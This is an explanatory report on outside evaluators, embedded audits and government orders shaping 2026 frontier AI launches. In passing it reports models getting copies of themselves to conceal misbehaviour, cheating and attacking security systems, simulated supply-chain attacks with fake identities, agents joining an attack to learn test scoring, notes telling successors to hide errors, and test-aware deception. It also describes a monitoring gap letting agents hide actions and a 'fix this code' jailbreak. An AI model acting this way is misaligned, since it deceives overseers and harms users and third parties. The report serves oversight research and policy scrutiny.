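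OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to hide them.

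This reasoning is sensible, but it makes it hard for behavioural tests to justify a delay, because evaluators can read visible misconduct as a sign that monitoring works and good behaviour as possible concealment. METR says that settling the matter takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-deployment evaluation doesn't provide.

OpenAI didn't visibly change Sol in response to METR's findings. METR had tested the final version, so OpenAI had little opportunity to retrain it. Sol evidently still tended to cheat, since it often attacked the surrounding security systems in OpenAI's later tests for the Astra launch.

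METR's agreement with OpenAI also limits what outsiders can learn from its report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential material, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so an alarming finding could stay private, and published findings may be milder on average than evaluators' findings overall. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

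### Findings that reached only the system card

Companies sometimes publish an unwelcome finding and launch the model without announcing a related change. For example, when Apollo tested GPT-5 in scenarios designed to tempt it, the model acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, half the rate of o3, and often reasoned about what the test was for. OpenAI published these results in the system card and didn't mention any resulting change. This is a mild case because the lower rate would have made a delay hard to justify.

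UK AISI found a more serious problem in GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that other people's programs depend on.

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its post on these tests on 28 September. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the general finding was already in Astra's system card, which described independent tests in which the model made simulated attacks of this kind and created fake identities. The launch announcement left out these tests and presented Astra as much better behaved than Sol, saying that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket sells software security products, so it has an interest in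 drawing attention to such attacks, but anyone can compare the system card with the announcement.

Both sets of results may be correct, because a model can improve on one kind of test and get worse on another. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to explain how its alignment tests related to the model's training, and added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The company didn't say what prompted the revision.

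The simulations don't show how often the finished product would attack anyone. OpenAI equipped the product with a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools. The system could catch an attack like the ones in the simulations, but OpenAI said it added the system because of its experience using Astra internally.

A company can also launch a model before a particular evaluator has tested it. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The article pointed out that a later review can find problems, but too late for the company to change safeguards before launch.

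### Whether an evaluator has stopped a launch

No known public record shows an external evaluator alone stopping or delaying a launch. Apollo came closest, but its advice concerned an early version that Anthropic was already working to fix, and there is no evidence that the launch date changed.

In the latest postponement, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it was delaying its newest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The delay is nearly as long as a typical leading model stays ahead, but the stated reason doesn't establish whether an outside evaluator had any part in the decision. Anthropic already had a strong reason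 to improve these safeguards, because its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests earlier in the year.

Outside evaluators seem to have delayed few launches, if any. Companies have announced several delays since 2025 without citing an evaluator's advice, though it would have been a respectable reason to give. Some cases may still be hidden, since confidentiality agreements could prevent disclosure and a company might prefer to take credit for the caution itself.

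### Useful advice or cheap advice

The record supports two readings. One is that evaluators matter because they improve safeguards, and release dates don't change because companies can usually fix before launch the problems that evaluators find. The other is that companies accept advice only when following it costs them little, and would reject advice that cost them several weeks of sales.

Many of the known cases fit both readings, because a company that acts on every serious warning and a company that cares only about its launch date would both patch a filter if it took two days. The two companies would act differently if a serious problem took a long time to fix.

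Suppose evaluators give Larkfield, the invented AI company, 40 findings over several years, each shortly before a planned launch. The table below shows how many of the ten findings of each kind Larkfield would fix before launching.

| Kind of finding | If serious findings matter | If only cheap advice matters |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, two-day fix | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Serious, three-week fix | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
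| Minor, two-day fix | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Minor, three-week fix | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Only cases in the second row can distinguish the readings, and the public record has few that clearly belong there. Retraining Claude Opus 4 required several kinds of changes, which supports the first reading, but Anthropic had found the fault itself. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with one known jailbreak unpatched and launched Astra despite the simulated attacks. Both launches support the second reading, although OpenAI could argue in each case that other safeguards made the remaining risk small.

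The missing retests are weak evidence for the second reading. For Opus 4 and GPT-5.5, the evaluator that had found the problem didn't confirm the repair before launch, although repeating a known test should take days rather than months. The companies' power over evaluators also supports that reading. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, for example, agreed to a reduced assessment of five business days with Astra and got four.

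OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted expensive delays after their own tests and incidents. A company that waits six weeks over its own staff's findings might also wait over an outsider's, so it is probably wrong to conclude that companies follow outside evaluators' advice only when doing so is inexpensive.

Better records could settle much of this. A company could give its planned launch date to a trusted third party before testing starts. The evaluator would rate the severity of each finding before hearing the company's reply, and the company would estimate how long a fix would take. The third party would record what the company did and whether the evaluator's repeat test on the released version succeeded. It could publish totals like those in the Larkfield table without revealing how any attack works.

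The repeat test should cover what the model can do as well as what its safeguards block. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report tests from both before and after they add safeguards, because either kind alone can mislead. In its small case study, GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. Likewise, if fewer attacks succeed on the repeat test, the safeguards may have improved or the released model may be less capable, and evaluators can tell which only by also testing the model without safeguards.

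## Evaluators working inside the companies since mid-2026

An evaluator who tests a finished model has to rely on the company's account of how it trained the model and what the model has done internally, as METR did with GPT-5. On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised to take in embedded evaluators, who would see more for themselves. Altman promised them "employee-like access".

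Both companies also promised not to control what the evaluators published. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

The negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or carry them to rivals. Ideas for preventing this included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time.

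Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve whole reports. The terms the companies later agreed to are better evidence than either side's account of the talks.

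### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

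Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

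OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

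The table compares the terms. "Unclear" means that public accounts don't settle the point.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 6 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duration | Unclear | 4 months | Unclear | 6 weeks | Unclear |
| Systems | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors, with three exclusions | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Model versions, test records and monitoring records from one training run | Approved models and safety documents | "Deep access", not defined |
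| Staff interviews | Unclear | Staff approved by OpenAI | Unclear | Staff approved by OpenAI | Unclear |
| Who sets the questions | METR controls its methods and criteria, according to Anthropic | Four claims agreed in advance | METR, within the selected run | Topic agreed in advance | Unclear |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined, and METR can dispute it publicly | Confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential material | Confidential material | Confidential material |
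| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto on findings about risk | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Yes, after redaction | Yes, after redaction | Yes, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | None | Unclear | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Role in release decisions | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |

The entries on payment are based on METR's *Featured Research*, which says METR doesn't accept compensation for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR raised commitments of around $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It can therefore risk offending a company more easily than an evaluator that depends on company fees, but it still needs companies to give it access.

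Goodfire's position is the least like an auditor's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work, because OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve their models. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still isn't well placed to judge models it has helped debug.

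Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of xAI also posted in support of the idea in September. Coverage of the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements mentions no equivalent at Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI, though one may exist. Google, Meta and xAI have promised under the White House Accord to hire external auditors, whose access could be much narrower.

Google and Meta have already shown METR more than their public products. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR could disclose a company's private information only with that company's approval. This was deep access by the standards of early 2026, but it differs from having METR's staff work inside a company with a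 desk and an internal account.

### What evaluators can check from inside

According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing the final version of a model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. For example, a company may have a good monitoring system that doesn't cover every team, or may ignore its warnings. An evaluator who can only send requests to the model cannot detect either problem.

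*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out four claims that Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make, and Apollo organises its work at OpenAI around them. All four concern subversion, which means a model undermining the measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control.

To check the first claim, that training didn't reward subversion, Apollo needs the training data and the records of what the model did and which actions earned rewards. OpenAI has published findings that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outside tester might notice that the finished model hides errors, but couldn't trace that behavior to the training that produced it.

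The second claim is that the model doesn't show subversive behaviour even in demanding tests. Outsiders can test this too, but Apollo can also test versions of the model saved during training, which may show when a behaviour appeared. This helps with models that recognise tests, because an earlier version may not yet have learned to recognise them.

The third claim is that no model attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using it. Evaluators can check this only against the company's own records. The fourth is that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. An outsider can read a model's reasoning if the company shares it, but needs access to the monitoring system to test this claim.

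Embedded evaluators could also help explain release decisions. An evaluator at Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, might see a plan dated 10 February to launch on 1 March, her own warning of 20 February, and a message of 22 February postponing the launch because of that warning.

OpenAI's terms could keep such evidence private. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that its warning had delayed a launch, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing or find a document that proved it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer had said.

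This rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken, and they may speak more freely if their remarks don't go straight into a public report. However, it works badly when the company itself is the subject, since the people who decide whether to attest may be those whose decisions are in question.

### The first exercises

Evaluators began working inside AI companies before the September promises. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The promises probably helped to turn such short exercises into longer ones with more people.

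The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was the first such exercise to attract wide attention. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, studied how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. They reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test they were taking was scored. OpenAI had published its own report, which the public could now compare with an account by people who didn't work there.

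OpenAI gave the investigators two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of only six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis often missed key details, was overconfident or was wrong.

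Embedded evaluators will keep having more records than they can read. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators struggle to inspect the huge volume of records that AI agents generate, and that the tools they use to do so also need evaluating. Three people with full access to a million records would still have to choose a few hundred to read, and they might miss the important one, particularly if an AI tool sorted the records.

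In the second exercise at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them stayed in the building.

METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, get around security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions. OpenAI reported fixes, but METR and Redwood had not verified them.

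This exercise is the clearest example of what inside access adds. An evaluator testing Codex from outside could not have examined the internal monitoring system or found a gap in it. OpenAI said the findings had "helped strengthen safeguards" as it expanded the system. They plausibly improved safety inside the company, and perhaps in later products that use similar monitoring. OpenAI did not say that the findings had changed the date or terms of any launch, although the exercise ended only 23 days before GPT-6 Astra came out.

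OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Apollo negotiated better terms in November, which let it explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo also has much more time, since six people working full-time for four months would put in roughly 500 working days, compared with at most 32 for the two researchers in the summer.

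### Reports since October

METR has published two further reviews based on private information from Anthropic. The review published on 20 October examined how Anthropic assessed the risk of misaligned models in important settings. It appeared five days after Anthropic announced the embedded arrangement, so it was probably well under way by then.

The second review, published on 5 November, attracted far more attention. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's internal estimates and interviews with its researchers. It concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. An outsider could have estimated the trend for public models, but Mowshowitz argues in *AI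 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR wrote that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said Anthropic had redacted details of what was driving the speedup because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that METR was worried about.

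His second reason is serious. If METR had found, for example, that one technique accounted for half of the speedup, naming it would have told every rival what to copy. But the same detail would help readers judge whether the speedup was likely to continue. Without such details, readers have METR's conclusion and its word that the hidden evidence supports it. This is still better than having only Anthropic's word, because METR published an uncomfortable finding about the company days before it sold its shares to the public, and while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

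McCandlish said this work had begun well before the embedded scheme and was separate from it. METR's list of publications up to 23 November includes no report presented as a product of its new agreement with Anthropic. OpenAI's evaluators had barely begun. Transluce announced its six-week pilot on 13 November and would finish around Christmas if it started that day. Apollo's four months would run until at least mid-March 2027. It is too early to judge these agreements by their results.

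### How the terms compare with the evaluators' demands

Evaluators and researchers had stated publicly what they wanted before either company signed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September signed by more than 100 people, set out five conditions. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who stand to gain from good terms.

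Both schemes do fairly well on the condition that companies should use several evaluators with different expertise. Independence is harder to assess. The letter says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company, and that their payment shouldn't depend on what they find. METR appears to meet both requirements. Too little is public about who pays whom to judge the others, and experiments in other industries suggest that this matters. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. The letter doesn't forbid this, but it gives every evaluator a reason to remain acceptable to the companies.

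The letter calls for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data and tools as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. METR's access at Anthropic comes close, but METR is barred from seeing model architecture, which that exception doesn't cover. OpenAI's scheme falls much further short because it limits each evaluator to agreed topics and, in Apollo's case, to particular models and periods.

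The letter also calls for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, direct contact with company boards, and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits. OpenAI's announcement has sections on settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These could cover some of those requests. METR asked developers for private interviews the day before Anthropic announced its terms, but the coverage of those terms doesn't report whether Anthropic agreed to the interviews.

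Apollo Research published its own criteria in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) on 30 September. It wanted evaluators to check specific safety claims and report publicly whether those claims held up, and its agreement with OpenAI follows that design. It also warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

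By the first of those tests, Apollo accepted less than it had asked for. On 29 September it argued that meaningful external testing requires the same access as an employee has. Seven weeks later it agreed to what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Apollo regards its right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the deal. That right makes the compromise easier to defend, because readers will at least know what Apollo couldn't examine.

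Resources are a problem at Anthropic too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people will miss things, but they can still examine a few important claims thoroughly, as long as they choose the claims and Anthropic can't predict their choices.

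### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Several safety researchers said OpenAI's scheme fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage employees who have something to report.

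OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October, which included access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what evaluators examine.

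OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

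Ahmad's description may well be accurate, but deep access to selected material isn't the same as an employee's access. A newly hired safety researcher can ask a colleague at lunch what worries him and follow up that afternoon, which Apollo can't do. A limited pilot may be a sensible start, but OpenAI could have said in September that it intended one. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge.

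OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety made the critics more suspicious. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After losing their jobs, the three said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of employee-like access. When the November terms came out, Korbak called that promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

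Korbak knows better than most outsiders what evaluators at OpenAI could and couldn't see, but he also has a grievance against the company. The public radio report doesn't include OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, and the order of events doesn't show that the company fired anyone for supporting outside evaluation. Whatever the reason he left, anyone can check his criticism of the terms by comparing the terms with Altman's words.

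### Why access may not affect launches

None of the published terms gives an embedded evaluator the power to approve, delay or stop a release. The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions don't require that power either, so a company could meet all of them and still release a model its evaluators objected to.

OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. That is a sensible choice after the Hugging Face incident, but it also means that OpenAI does not hold any particular launch until the results are in. It launched eight language models between September and mid-November 2026, and at that pace it would launch more than a dozen others before Apollo's four months were over.

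An evaluator's finding could still affect a release through the company's own rules. METR's November report came close to doing so. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its automated-research threshold, which applies once AI doubles the pace of progress.

Anthropic can reasonably dispute this. METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed most, but not all, of the speedup to AI. If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 70% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.7. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. METR can supply the evidence, but Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own threshold and whether its conditions for a delay apply.

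Anthropic announced its six-week delay 25 days after METR's report, but it cited hacking rather than the pace of research, so the timing is poor evidence that METR influenced the decision. METR may know more than it has published. It had six people inside the company that autumn, and the terms Anthropic announced in October allow them to report on the company's practices without Anthropic's approval.

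## What government orders and laws have done to releases

None of the outside evaluators described so far could order a company to keep a model off the market. In June 2026 the US government used that kind of power for the first time, and Anthropic withdrew its newest models three days after launching them.

### Fable 5's first week

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before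 the launch and found no universal jailbreak. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable too. Its researchers found a way past one of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw during a call with White House officials about something else, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

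Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, and the rule also covered its own foreign employees, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

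This is the clearest evidence of a changed release decision since the first pledges in 2023. Anthropic said publicly that it wanted to keep selling the model, but withdrew it within five hours of receiving the letter. Both sides agree that the order caused the withdrawal. Anthropic seems to have known about Amazon's finding before the government did, and it kept the model on sale until the order came.

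### How serious the flaw was

Amazon's researchers gave Fable software with known weaknesses. When they asked it to review the code for security issues, it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote repairs, and the researchers turned these by hand into scripts that could test them. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) takes this description from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. An attacker could use the same trick to find weaknesses, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. But people defending their own systems need to make this kind of request too. Moussouris therefore argued that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the problem, and that trying to would only make the model worse for defenders.

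Anthropic called the flaw minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same weaknesses. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, but every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

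David Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He wrote on 13 June that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks thought a way around the safeguards on a cyberweapon was serious, and he said Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, a small flaw in the safeguards of a very capable model may be more dangerous than a large flaw in those of a weak one, because the next jailbreak might unlock more.

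That is a reasonable worry, but Amazon's finding was weak evidence for it. The technique brought out an ability that weaker models already offered, and nobody has published an example of it bringing out the hacking skills that set Mythos apart. Much of the evidence on Anthropic's side comes from interested parties, since Anthropic ran the comparison tests and chose Moussouris as a reviewer. But other people can repeat those tests, and the government has published no evidence for them to check.

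Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the controls. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. An unnamed source told the news site Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the flaw.

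Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. The government's secrecy makes both the suspicion and the denial hard to verify.

Part of the government's process worked badly, whichever side is right about the flaw. If the flaw was serious, government testers either missed it before launch or failed to get anyone to act on it. If it was minor, the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's account, over something many other models could also do.

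The legal basis is also disputed. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) identifies a 2018 export-control law as the most likely basis. That law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department often does this for chips going to particular buyers in China, but it had never used the power so broadly, against every foreign national in the world. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't designed these powers for publicly available AI systems. Anthropic complied within hours, before a court could have ruled on the question.

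### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Reddie (2026), he said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. A leading model typically stays ahead for seven weeks, and the withdrawal lasted about two-fifths of that time.

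In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier works in more than 99% of cases and that Fable passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which partly supports Moussouris's warning.

A US official said CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic, however, says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. But if CAISI thought that highly of the old safeguards, the case for withdrawing the model looks weaker.

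If the official's account is right, government testers rejected a repair and Anthropic had to improve it before selling the model again. With Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.5, the evaluators that had found problems never confirmed the repairs before launch. This case probably differed because Anthropic needed the government's agreement. However, the new classifier targets only one technique, so it does little about the government's broader worry that another could unlock much more of what Mythos can do.

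Anthropic also made new promises. It will give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models, with staff on hand to help. It will also provide computing power for government research and round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale has four criteria:

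- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score higher on the last, since the key request was three words long. A shared scale would have shown more precisely where the two sides disagreed in June, but it wouldn't have settled the argument, because they would have weighed these criteria differently.

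### Requests that a company may refuse

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that took a voluntary approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The voluntary federal review agreed in August can also last up to 30 days.

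The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. That limit applies only to agencies' actions under that section, and another clause preserves their existing powers under other laws. The letter to Anthropic therefore didn't necessarily conflict with the order, even though it had much the same effect as mandatory licensing.

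OpenAI was the next company to launch a model of similar ability. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and opened the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July, after CAISI did more testing.

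OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had started with a small group at the government's request and didn't want this to become the long-term default. It had also concluded that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was below the Critical threshold for hacking in its own framework. The government therefore probably changed the launch. But OpenAI also wrote that it was releasing the model in phases because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use such a large advance. It might have staged the release even without the request, though probably with fewer restrictions.

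The White House denies that it approved anything. When news came that the wider launch could go ahead, an official said, "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official added that companies alone decide timing and scope. That accurately describes the executive order, but it is less convincing as an account of OpenAI's position in late June, when its main rival's best public model had been offline for two weeks because of a letter from the same administration. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

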